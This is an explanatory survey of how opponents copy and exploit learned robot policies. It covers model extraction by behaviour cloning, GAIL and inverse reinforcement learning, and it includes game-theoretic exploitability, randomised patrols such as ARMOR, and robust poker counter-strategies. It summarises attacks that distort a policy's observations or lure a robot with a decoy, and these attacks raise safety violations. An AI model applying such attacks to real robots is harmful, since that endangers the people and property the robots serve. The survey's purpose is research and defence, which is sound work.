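# Adversarial imitation of robot behaviour: how an opponent can exploit learned movement policies

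## What an opponent can learn from watching a robot

In adversarial imitation of robot behaviour, an opponent copies a robot's learned way of moving to use the copy against it. The subject draws on robotics, computer security and game theory. It matters wherever a robot encounters someone who gains from its failure, such as the other team in a football match, an intruder who times a patrol, or a driver who wants an automated car to give way. Security researchers call the opponent the attacker and the robot the victim, and these terms are convenient even for games such as football. The attacker's model of the victim is called the copy, though papers also use imitator, replica and surrogate.

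### Learned policies

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) write it as a function π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is deterministic and can be written as π(s) = a.

In current robots, the rule that turns readings into actions is usually a neural network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical case, a two-legged robot with twelve powered joints that walks, goose-steps, runs, climbs stairs and jumps. Each set of readings has 50 numbers, including joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, the operator's commanded speed and the previous action. Fifty times a second, the network takes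 in the last 21 sets (1,050 numbers) and outputs a target position for each joint. A simpler controller then converts the targets into torques.

Engineers train such a rule rather than writing it by hand. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training adjusts its parameters to favour those that receive a higher numerical reward. They ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for up to 40,000 rounds. They varied the friction of the floor, the mass of the body, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command took effect, and shoved the robots at intervals, so that the policy would still work in the real world, which no simulation matches exactly. Robots that handle objects more often learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task by controlling the robot and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions. The largest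 networks of this kind, vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements.

Training usually stops once a policy is deployed, so what an attacker learns about it one week still holds the next. Wu and colleagues loaded the finished network onto the robot's own computer and ran it with no further training on the hardware. *Push the Limit* (2026) reports the same procedure for a full-scale humanoid that sprints and corners at speed. Vision-language-action models also typically stay frozen during use, according to *Dejavu* (2025), partly because real robots lack the computing power for frequent retraining. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) covers exceptions, including systems that update some of their parameters while the robot works and others whose parameters stay fixed but whose behaviour changes with the demonstrations or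 feedback they receive as input.

Many trained policies act with little or no randomness, although they learned with a good deal of it. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, give the standard form of a policy in reinforcement learning as a = μ(o) + Σ(o)ε, where o is what the robot observes, μ(o) is the mean action, ε is random noise and Σ(o) scales the noise. The noise lets training find better actions. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe switching it off at deployment as common practice, because random controllers fall short on reliability, safety and traceability. Switching it off can lower performance. The mean action is not generally equivalent to sampling from the trained policy, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning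 for Robotics* (2026), and in the experiments of *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) the gap between noisy and noiseless performance tended to widen as the training noise grew.

Many policies learned from demonstrations are generative models, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, but they often perform about as well without the randomness. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, ran the same policies with fresh noise, with the noise set to zero, and with the average of 64 sampled actions. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, success was 97%, 97% and 95%. On Tool-Hang, which demands more precision, it was 80%, 78% and 76%. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in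 Robot Learning*, extended the finding about averaging to vision-language-action models. However, *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) reports that sampling still improved overall success over executing the mean. Removing the noise therefore lowers success slightly, and sometimes not at all, so an attacker should expect that many designers have removed it.

### Four levels of access

How much an attacker can learn depends on their access to the robot. They might only watch it, or they might be able to interact with it, query its policy with chosen inputs, or read the policy's parameters.

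An opponent watching a robot from the touchline or on video sees only its movements. Amir and colleagues, who study how an owner could recognise a stolen policy from camera footage, use the term "Physical Observation Gap" for the difficulties this creates. A camera records motion but not the motor commands behind it. Inertia and friction change the effect of those commands before it becomes visible, the camera's frames are not synchronised with the policy's time steps, and sensor noise adds further error. Amir and colleagues could still detect a hidden signature in the movements, but they were looking for a known signal, which a spy would not know. Much of the literature on copying policies assumes that the attacker can observe far more. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, call their attacker's observations passive, but this attacker sees every state,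 action and reward perfectly and has a replica of the victim's environment.

An attacker who shares the space with the robot can also provoke it with a feint, a blocked path or a sudden stop, and see how the policy responds to situations it would seldom enter by itself. Chen and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who can put the robot to work in its normal environment and record states and actions, but cannot alter the states and knows nothing about the network's structure, parameters or training method. Their proof that the attack works assumes more access, because it lets the attacker pick states at random and feed them to the policy.

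An attacker who can query the model does not have to create a situation physically to see how the robot would respond. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against vision-language-action models, describes one kind of attacker who submits images and instructions of their choice and sees only the resulting sequence of actions. An opponent on the pitch rarely has this access, but someone running the same model on a test bench does.

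The other kind of attacker in the same paper can compute the policy's gradients, which show exactly how a small change in the input would change the action. Anyone who has the policy's parameters can do this. Such an attacker doesn't need a copy of the policy because they already have the original.

### Three ways to make a copy

Security researchers use the term model extraction for rebuilding a model from its observed inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues showed that for policies this problem is formally equivalent to imitation learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's example. An attacker can therefore use existing imitation learning methods, with the victim as the expert.

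Behaviour cloning is the simplest of these methods. The attacker records the situations the victim faces and the actions it takes, then trains a network on these pairs by supervised learning. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as minimising −E[log π_θ(a | s)] over the copy's parameters θ, which raises the probability that the copy assigns to the victim's action a in situation s. The method needs no simulator and no knowledge of the victim's purpose. It has trouble when the victim acts differently in the same situation. A copy that outputs a single action and is trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the victim's actions. If a goalkeeper sometimes dives left and sometimes right, such a copy stays in the middle, which the goalkeeper never does. Small errors also accumulate, because each one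 takes the copy a little further from the recorded situations. Datres and colleagues found only limited variety of this kind in standard simulated benchmarks, where deterministic regression remained competitive, so averaging may be a problem for attackers less often than the theory suggests.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. One, the copy, learns to imitate the victim's behaviour, while the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish samples of the victim's behaviour from samples of the copy's. The copy receives a reward whenever the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the victim's, and training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. Because the copy acts during training, it is exposed to the results of its own mistakes, which does not happen in behaviour cloning. This means the attacker needs an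 environment in which the copy can act, normally a simulator.

The word "adversarial" in that name refers to the contest between the two networks during training, not to an attack on anyone. Wu and colleagues use a closely related method, the adversarial motion prior, to make a humanoid walk more like a person. Their discriminator D looks at pairs of successive body states and learns to output +1 for captured human motion and −1 for the policy's own. The policy receives a bonus of α · max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²), which is largest when D outputs +1 for the robot's motion and zero when it outputs −1. The discriminator needs only body states and no record of motor commands, which suits an attacker who can only watch the robot.

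Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward, in effect the goal, that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Several goals usually fit the same record, so the result is a hypothesis, but a correct guess helps an opponent to anticipate the victim in situations that nobody recorded. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies a variant to a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, whose training allowed it to break a speed rule about 5% of the time. The attacker inferred the rule and built a copy of the robot's policy from recorded runs, then used both to distort the sensor data that the policy received. Two comparison attacks with the same access, which aimed only to push the copy's output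 off course, raised the average violation cost from 9.0% with no attack to 34.7% and 30.8%. The attack that also used the inferred rule raised it significantly further than either. Most opponents cannot tamper with a robot's sensor data, but the inference used only recorded runs.

### What the knowledge is worth

In game theory, exploitability measures how much an opponent gains from knowing a policy. The opponent's best response is the policy that scores highest against that fixed policy. Exploitability is the amount a best response earns beyond the value of the game, which is the payoff each side can guarantee itself when both play perfectly. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines a player's exploitability as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

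Suppose a robot goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time and right 30%. It saves any shot to the side it chose, and any shot to the other side scores. If the keeper dived each way equally often, every kicker would score 50% of the time whatever they did, and that is the value of the game. Against the keeper that favours its left, a kicker who knows about the habit does best by shooting right every time, which scores 70%. The keeper's exploitability is the difference, 20 percentage points. A kicker who mirrored the keeper's proportions, shooting right 70% of the time and left 30%, would score only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Always shooting right is also easy to exploit, because a keeper that adapted by always diving right would save every shot, but a keeper with a frozen policy can't adapt.

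Real contests involve too many situations to work out a best response on paper. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) get round this by fixing one side's policy, which makes that side part of the environment. Standard single-agent reinforcement learning can then search for a best response. The paper adds that exploitability alone is a crude measure of a player. A strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, but they differ in how much training an opponent needs to beat them.

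The goalkeeper example shows how much observation an opponent needs when the victim acts at random. After n observed dives, the share that went left has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share, and for p near one half this is about 0.5/√n. To tell a 55% habit from an even split at two standard errors, the kicker needs 0.05 = 2 × 0.5/√n, which gives √n = 20 and n = 400. A 70% habit takes only about 25 dives to detect. Even after 400 dives, a true 55% habit will reach the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, and exploiting it gains the kicker five extra goals in a hundred shots. The kicker can still act before the habit is proven, because if the keeper is in fact even, shooting away from the side that has led so far does not lower the chance of scoring.

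A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so an opponent who sees that action once can predict it. Suppose that a goalkeeper dives left whenever the kicker's run-up is wide and right whenever it is narrow, and that kickers use the two run-ups equally often. A tally of dives would show a 50–50 split, which suggests that the keeper can't be exploited. But a kicker who has spotted the rule scores every time, so the exploitability is 50 percentage points.

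A deterministic policy is only certain to repeat an action when it is in exactly the same state. The humanoid of Wu and colleagues acts on 1,050 numbers, and no two moments of a match will reproduce all of them. The attacker therefore has to generalise from similar moments, which is what a copy of the policy does. An onlooker also can't see some of the inputs, such as the operator's speed command, so a deterministic policy that depends on them will look partly random.

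### What a copy is for

An attacker may want a copy of a robot's policy to perform the same task, to predict the robot's moves, or to rehearse attacks offline. A copy that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another, so a claim to have "copied" a policy means little unless we know which purpose the copy was tested for.

Chen and colleagues call it accuracy extraction when a copy earns about as much reward as the original policy, and fidelity extraction when it behaves the same way, mistakes included. A rival company that wants a working goalkeeper without paying for the training needs only accuracy. Amir and colleagues, who regard trained policies as a new form of intellectual property, worry about this kind of theft. A copy that saves as many shots as the original but dives the other way would suit the company, but it would mislead a kicker who used it to predict the original's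 dives.

To forecast a robot's movements, an attacker needs a model that is accurate, but only in the situations the attacker will meet. For example, a kicker does not need to model how a robot goalkeeper walks back to its line. The forecast must also arrive in time for the kicker to change the shot.

An attacker can rehearse on the copy, trying one attack after another without risk and without alerting the victim's owner. Behzadan and Hsu proposed this use in 2019. It depends on the copy sharing the victim's weak points, which is hard to assume. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested disturbances prepared on one cloned policy against others trained by different methods. On a simulated manipulation task called Square, a disturbance prepared on a plain behaviour-cloning policy cut that policy's success to 7%, from 64% under random noise. A diffusion policy, which is a generative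 model, still succeeded 93% of the time under the same disturbance. However, a disturbance prepared on the diffusion policy did transfer to the plain one, which then succeeded only 4% of the time. An attacker whose copy differs in kind from the victim may therefore rehearse attacks that fail against the victim.

### Predictability and brittleness

A well-informed opponent can beat a robot by exploiting either of two weaknesses, predictability and brittleness. A robot is predictable to the extent that an observer can accurately forecast its next actions. It is brittle if it fails in situations unlike those in its training, whether or not anyone can forecast the failure.

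Pan and colleagues found a clear example of predictability while studying something else. In some positions in the block-pushing task Push-T, the block lies symmetrically in front of the robot, so going round it to the left or to the right is equally good. They sampled many actions from the policy in one such position, each from different random noise, and every trajectory went to the same side. This works well for pushing blocks, where the policy had a 97% success rate, but in a contest an opponent who had seen it would know which side to guard.

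*RoboAda* (2026) gives an example of brittleness, in which a robot's body changes in a way its cameras cannot show but its policy stays frozen. The policy still issues commands suited to the old body, and in the altered body they produce a different motion from the one intended. The robot can fail even though its plan is usually still right. An opponent could exploit such a failure without predicting any of the robot's movements. Attackers can also train an adversarial policy to move around a particular victim in ways that make it fail.

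The two weaknesses need different fixes. Choosing dives at random makes a robot goalkeeper harder to predict, but it is just as likely to slip on wet grass. Training on wet grass will keep the goalkeeper on its feet, but it may still dive left 70% of the time.

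## Randomised patrols and opponents who watch first, 2006 to 2018

The theory of acting at random against a watchful opponent comes largely from security games, which model guards who have more places to protect than they can cover at once. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker observes it for as long as they like before acting. Game theorists call a contest with this order of moves a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. The assumption that the attacker can watch first suits a robot with a frozen policy.

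### Why a random commitment beats a fixed one

Suppose one guard protects two doors. The defender loses 3 if an attacker breaks in at the first door and 2 at the second, but a break-in fails if the guard is there. If the guard always stands at the first door, the attacker uses the second and the defender loses 2 a night; if the guard always stands at the second, the defender loses 3. If the guard instead stands at the first door on a random 60% of nights, the expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 at the first door and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 at the second. An attacker who knows these percentages can do no better, because they don't know where the guard will be tonight. With an even split, the attacker would choose the first door every time, and the expected loss would be 1.5.

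Committing first can bring a further advantage when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a small game with two actions for the leader. If both sides move at once, the leader earns 2 at the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The leader can earn 3.5 by committing first to an even mix of its two actions, because the follower then prefers a different reply that is better for the leader.

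### Entropy above a reward floor

The guard could work out the right proportions only by knowing what the attacker stood to gain. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) considers defenders who lack this knowledge, such as the operators of drones that watch over food convoys in a humanitarian crisis. An attacker might want to shoot down a drone, disrupt a convoy or harm refugees. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the attacker knows the drone's whole policy and current state, and so could predict every action if the policy were deterministic. Its solution is to make the policy as random as possible while keeping the expected reward above a chosen minimum.

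The measure of randomness is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible actions. It is zero when the action is certain and one bit for a fair coin. A policy has one such distribution for every state, so Paruchuri and colleagues weight each state by how often the drone visits it. If x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the drone takes action a in state s during a mission, the problem is to maximise

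−Σ x(s, a) log₂ [x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)]

subject to Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ E_min, where r is the reward for each action and E_min is the floor. A further set of constraints makes the visits consistent with how the drone can move.

For example, a drone might have to choose once between two routes worth 10 and 8, and be required to average at least 9.5. If it takes the second route with probability q, it earns 10 − 2q on average, so q can be at most 0.25. Entropy grows as q approaches 0.5, so the best choice is q = 0.25, which gives −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits. The drone gives up 5% of its maximum reward for 81% of the maximum entropy. An attacker who always bets on the first route will still be right three times out of four. Maximising entropy avoids having to model the attacker, but it ignores what a correct guess is worth.

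The calculation looked difficult with many states. Paruchuri and colleagues stated that the entropy function is neither convex nor concave, so a solver would not be guaranteed to find the best policy in reasonable time. They therefore approximated the problem with linear programs, which computers solve quickly. Their preferred method, BRLP, starts from a very random policy, usually one that picks every action equally often. It then finds the policy with the highest reward that still gives each action at least a fraction β of its probability under the random policy. At β = 0 the result is the best deterministic policy, and at β = 1 it is the random policy. The method tries β = ½, raises β if the reward is above the floor or lowers it if below, and keeps halving the interval until the reward matches the floor.

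For the two routes, β = ½ guarantees the second route half of its even share, or 25%, so BRLP finds the exact answer at the first attempt. It does less well when some alternatives sacrifice more reward than others. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 5, and the floor is again 9.5. BRLP gives the second and third routes the same minimum, although each use of the third loses five times as much reward. It chooses the routes 83%, 8% and 8% of the time, which gives 0.82 bits of entropy. The true optimum is about 63%, 34% and 3%, which gives 1.11 bits. The gap was smaller in the paper's own tests, on ten simulated drone missions with 28 to 40 states and randomly generated rewards. Solving the entropy problem directly gave only about 10% more entropy than BRLP, which was about seven times faster. A drone that could accept half the maximum reward reached the maximum entropy.

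In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) proved that the direct problem, maximising a policy's entropy while keeping its reward above a threshold, is a convex optimisation problem, contrary to an earlier claim. It is convex because each term in the objective has the form −x log(x/y), where y is the total number of visits to the state, and this function is concave in x and y together. A standard solver can therefore find the optimum efficiently, so designers now have little reason to accept the approximation.

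### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR is the best-known early use of these ideas outside the laboratory. The program has scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007 and dog patrols in the airport's terminals since November 2007. Unlike the entropy method, ARMOR includes a model of the attacker. Pita and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, each with its own gains and losses. The police don't know which type they will face, only how likely each one is. The program finds the best probabilities for the police to commit to, then draws each schedule from them. In the largest game, the police had 784 possible assignments of dogs to the eight terminals.

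*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police used a fixed sequence of checkpoints that eventually repeated, so an observer could work out which one would be open on a given day. Replacing that sequence with a random draw clearly made the checkpoints less predictable, but it is much harder to show that it made the airport safer.

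Most of the numerical evidence comes from the model itself. Three dogs assigned by ARMOR scored better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, for example, the expected reward to the police was 1.37 with three dogs and −1.47 with six. The comparison shows how much weighting can matter, but ARMOR chose its schedule to maximise this score, using target values supplied by experts. If those values are wrong, the advantage may shrink or disappear. Taylor and colleagues found that making successful attacks four times as damaging left the schedules for one and three checkpoints unchanged, but they warn that such games can be very sensitive to errors in the payoffs.

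Laboratory experiments tested the assumptions about the attacker. Volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates, whose defences stood in for the patrols, and were paid according to their results. Some could see the probabilities behind the defences perfectly, others partly or not at all. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every condition. This result is more persuasive than the model's own score because people don't always choose the best reply. However, volunteers may behave differently from terrorists.

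There is little data on whether ARMOR stopped attackers at the airport. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 that uncovered firearms, but call the data "not conclusive". They had no comparable figures from before ARMOR, and a larger security budget had meanwhile allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once instead of one. Nor can anyone count the attacks that the patrols deterred. The police were satisfied with the schedules and in practice left them unchanged, which is good evidence that ARMOR was usable but does little to show that it stopped attackers.

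### Unpredictable paths

An opponent who follows a robot through a building cares about its whole route, so Savas and colleagues measured the entropy of complete paths. They modelled the robot's task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The entropy of the path is Σ L(s) ξ(s), where L(s) is the uncertainty about the next state when the robot is in s, and ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to s.

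Choosing evenly at every fork usually doesn't make a robot's path as unpredictable as possible. If a corridor's left branch leads to one exit and its right branch leads to three, a robot that turns left half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the three right-hand exits has a path entropy of 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 3 = 1.79 bits. Turning right three times out of four makes all four paths equally likely and raises the entropy to 2 bits. The method of Savas and colleagues finds the probabilities that maximise entropy over the whole process at once. It also accepts tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter region A" or "visit A before B", and guarantees a chosen probability of completing them.

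For some tasks, entropy has no maximum. If a robot may wait at a door for any length of time, making the wait longer and more variable adds entropy without limit, even if the robot always goes through the same door. An attacker interested only in which door the robot uses can learn it just as easily. On an endless patrol, total entropy can be infinite, so the useful measure is entropy per step. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) later solved the problem of maximising entropy per step for tasks that the robot must complete with certainty, but left open the case in which the state is only partly observable.

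### When the attacker's model is wrong

An attacker who relies on a copy also takes a risk, because the copy may be inaccurate or the victim may have changed. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this risk with computer programs that play two-player poker. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for five million hands, and counted how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation. From these counts they built a model of the program and computed a best response to it. The models needed far fewer hands when the victim played a trivial opponent that called and raised at random than when it played itself or a strong opponent, because the random play led the victim into a wide range of situations.

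The best responses beat the programs they were built for. Johanson and colleagues measure winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which folding every hand loses 750. Against a weak program called A60, the best response won 2,170, while a program close to equilibrium won only 93. But the best responses built for the other six programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 a hand. Even a small error in the model reduced winnings considerably. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run, yet the best response to one won 30% less against the other than that program's own best response did. A robot's opponent would face a similar problem after the robot's software was updated.

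Johanson and colleagues' remedy is the restricted Nash response. The attacker assumes that the victim follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the attacker most, then solves the resulting game for an equilibrium. At p = 1 this gives the ordinary best response to the model, and at p = 0 it ignores the model and gives an equilibrium policy. They proved that the resulting policy is always the most profitable response to the model among policies that are no more exploitable.

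If the goalkeeper that seems to dive left 70% of the time follows this habit with probability p and chooses freely otherwise, it dives left at least 0.7p of the time. The kicker should always shoot right if 0.7p is more than one half, which requires p to be above about 71%. Below that, the keeper can dive right often enough to cancel out its habit, so the kicker should shoot left or right with equal probability.

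In poker the change is gradual, and a little caution reduces winnings surprisingly little. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that an ideal opponent could win only about 100 a hand from each response. The response to one strong program, PsOpti4, still won 85 a hand from it, compared with 137 for the pure best response and 36 for the near-equilibrium program. For the two nearly identical programs, using the wrong model now made little difference, with winnings of 105 instead of 111. Against A60, however, caution cut winnings from 2,170 to 582. Averaged over all eight opponents, the restricted responses did about as well as the near-equilibrium program, so an attacker gains mainly when the model is roughly right. Johanson and Bowling later addressed attackers with inaccurate or incomplete information in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*.

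Safe exploitation sets a stricter standard. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it as profiting from an opponent's weak play while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out which departures from equilibrium meet this standard in repeated games. The attacker can risk only what the victim's mistakes have already given away. Suppose the goalkeeper sometimes fails to dive. When that happens, a kicker who chooses sides evenly is certain to score instead of scoring half the time, and is half a goal ahead of the value of the game. The kicker can then safely shoot right on the next kick, because that risks at most half a goal. A keeper that always dives but favours its left gives nothing away, since a kicker who chooses sides evenly scores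 50% against any mixture of left and right. A strictly safe kicker therefore could not exploit that habit.

A weaker guarantee gives the attacker more freedom. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011) describes a method that keeps a set of policies containing the opponent's true one with high probability, and plays less cautiously as observations narrow the set. Its expected payoff stays above the guaranteed minimum with high probability, but not always. The method let a table-tennis robot prepare for a forehand or a backhand before the human served, which helped it return more balls. Stricter methods have mostly been limited to small games. Jeary and Turrini note that the usual way of computing them does not extend to full-size no-limit poker, and Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still calls the effectiveness of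 opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited".

### Acting falsely while watched

A victim can also deliberately introduce errors into the attacker's model. The poker results suggest how much the victim could gain, because a best response loses in the same way whether the error in its model is accidental or planted. The best response to A60 lost 620 a hand to the near-equilibrium program, almost as much as folding every time. A player who imitated A60 while being watched and then switched to near-equilibrium play could expect to win about that much until the attacker noticed.

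Displaying a false habit does harm if the opponent can exploit it straight away. Suppose that a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time for 25 kicks, roughly enough to make the habit detectable. If the kickers exploit it from the start, the keeper concedes 0.2 extra goals per kick, or five in all. It then dives right every time, and a kicker who trusts the model scores nothing instead of the usual 50%. The keeper needs ten such kicks to recover its five goals. It is unlikely to get them, because a kicker who expected to score 70% of the time would have only a 0.8% chance of missing four in a row, and would probably notice the change by then. False behaviour therefore works best where conceding matters little, as in a friendly match or a public training session. Kickers can protect themselves by giving more weight to what the keeper does when the result matters.

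To mislead observers, the owner of a robot with a frozen policy would have to show one policy in public and load another for the match, or train a single policy that behaves differently on a signal. ARMOR doesn't need deception, because its calculation already assumes that attackers know the probabilities. The newspaper and television coverage of the program therefore does not weaken it.

### From patrols to moving bodies

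The first problem in applying these methods to a fast-moving robot is the number of choices. The linear programs need a variable for every pair of state and action, and the drone missions had at most 40 states. The humanoid described in the previous section sets twelve joint positions fifty times a second. With only ten positions for each joint, it would have 10¹² possible actions in each state. Restricted Nash response requires a game that a computer can solve, and even the simplified poker that Johanson and colleagues used had 6.45 billion states.

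BRLP also assumes that every action is tolerable some of the time, because it mixes the best policy with one that chooses evenly among all actions. A drone that picks a poor route loses some reward, but a humanoid that picks its joint positions at random falls over. For a humanoid, the designer must first find several complete movements that all work, such as passing an opponent on either side, and then randomise among those. Small random changes to each motor command can add many bits of entropy, but inertia can smooth them out, so the robot still arrives where the opponent expected it.

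Physical movement can also reveal a random choice before the action is complete. A goalkeeper's lean can show which way the dive will go, whereas attackers don't learn where tonight's checkpoint is until they get there. A fast enough opponent can react to the movement without knowing the policy, so it matters when the robot commits to a side as well as how likely it is to choose each one. Stackelberg models of patrols leave this out because, in these models, the attacker chooses a target before seeing the outcome of the random choice.

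Assuming that the attacker knows the policy perfectly is too pessimistic for most robots. A rival will never be able to observe and count five million penalties by a football robot. A table of frequencies also cannot predict moves in situations the attacker has never seen, though a copy of the policy that generalises can.

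## Copying a policy by watching or provoking it, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, three research groups built copies that generalise in this way and used them to attack the originals. Behzadan and Hsu recorded a policy's behaviour without interfering. Li, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, had one robot provoke another by getting in its way. Chen and colleagues ran the victim policy themselves and worked out from its actions which algorithm had trained it. Only Li and colleagues worked with mobile robots, while the other two groups attacked policies for two simple computer tasks.

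### Recording a policy that balances a pole

Behzadan and Hsu used CartPole, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The victims were three policies, one trained with each of the reinforcement learning algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. DQN estimates the value of every action in a state, written Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest value. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. The attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each victim's play. A full episode lasts 500 steps, so the largest record is equivalent to ten full episodes.

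The attacker trained the copies with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method that gives a learner a head start from an expert's examples. A copy first trains on the record alone. One part of its training objective is

max_b [m(b) + Q(s, b)] − Q(s, v),

where v is the victim's recorded action, b runs over all possible actions, and the margin m(b) is 0 for v and 0.8 for any other. This reaches zero only when the copy values the victim's action at least 0.8 above every alternative. Other parts make the values consistent with the rewards in the record, so the attacker has to see those rewards. The copy then practises in the attacker's replica of the environment. Behzadan and Hsu stopped after 100,000 training steps, before the copies had mastered the task, because they needed only a rough guide to which actions would harm the victim.

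In one experiment, a separate network learned when to interfere. At each step, it could leave the victim alone or alter the victim's observations to make it take the action that the copy rated worst. Each interference carried a small penalty, and at the end of the episode the network received a reward equal to the victim's shortfall from a perfect score. Behzadan and Hsu called this shortfall regret and used it to measure the damage. Average regret was between 478 and 491 for all nine copies, with about 6 to 11 interferences per episode. CartPole gives one point per step, so the victims kept the pole up for only about 9 to 22 of a possible 500 steps. Copies made from 1,000 steps did almost as much damage as copies made from 5,000.

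These figures are weak evidence of how good the copies were. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every interference succeeded, which in effect let the attacker choose the victim's action. In the standard version of CartPole, pushing the cart the same way at every step topples the pole in about nine steps, so an attacker with that power hardly needs a copy. The printed algorithm also uses the victim's own policy whenever the attacker does not interfere, so the attacker would have to practise against the victim itself.

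The other experiment tested the copies more directly. The attacker used the fast gradient sign method, which works out how each input number affects a network's choice and then shifts every number slightly to make the usual choice less likely. The attacker used the copy to compute each disturbance. If the disturbance changed the copy's action, the attacker showed the same disturbed observation to the victim, and a transfer succeeded if the victim's action changed too. The table gives the average number of successful transfers per 500-step episode.

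| Victim's training algorithm | Copy made from 1,000 steps | 2,500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

With 5,000 recorded steps, the attacker could change the victim's action at about a third of all steps, whichever algorithm had trained the victim. For A2C, half as much data worked almost as well. However, the experiment counted only changed actions and did not measure how often the pole fell. It also lacked a comparison with random disturbances of the same size, so some of these changes may not have required a copy. Policies trained with A2C and PPO often sample their actions from a probability distribution, so their actions can change without any disturbance. Behzadan and Munir had also found in 2017 that disturbances can transfer between policies trained separately in the same environment.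 Transfer improved with more data for every victim, which is the best evidence that the recordings helped.

Few opponents of a robot could meet the assumptions behind these attacks. The attacker must see the policy's reward signal, but a deployed robot may not produce one, because a policy that has stopped learning doesn't need it. The attacker must also change the policy's inputs, which normally requires breaking into the robot's software or sensors. Behzadan and Hsu suggested limited randomisation as a defence but did not test it.

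### Getting in a robot's way

An opponent can influence what a robot observes without touching its sensors, by moving within the robot's view. Li and colleagues considered a victim robot that drives to a goal and swerves around obstacles. The attacker is another robot that poses as an obstacle and tries to lead the victim to a place chosen by the attacker's owner, such as a pothole, a cage or an area without radio contact. At the start, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's software, goal or sensor range.

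The simulated victims followed hand-written avoidance rules, not learned policies. One of the rules, the artificial potential field, treats an obstacle as if it repelled the robot. The strength of the push is

k(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ²,

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the distance beyond which the robot ignores it, and k is a constant. With k = 1 and ρ₀ = 2 metres, an obstacle one metre away produces a push of 0.5, and an obstacle half a metre away produces a push of 6. The other rule, the dynamic window approach, simulates the paths that would result from different speeds and turning rates. It scores each path on its direction, speed and clearance from obstacles, and the robot takes the first step of the best one.

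Rules like these produce much the same response every time, and the attack exploits this regularity. Someone who knew the potential-field formula could recover k and ρ₀ from two exact measurements of the push at different distances. Li and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which rule the victim uses, so it has to fit a more general model.

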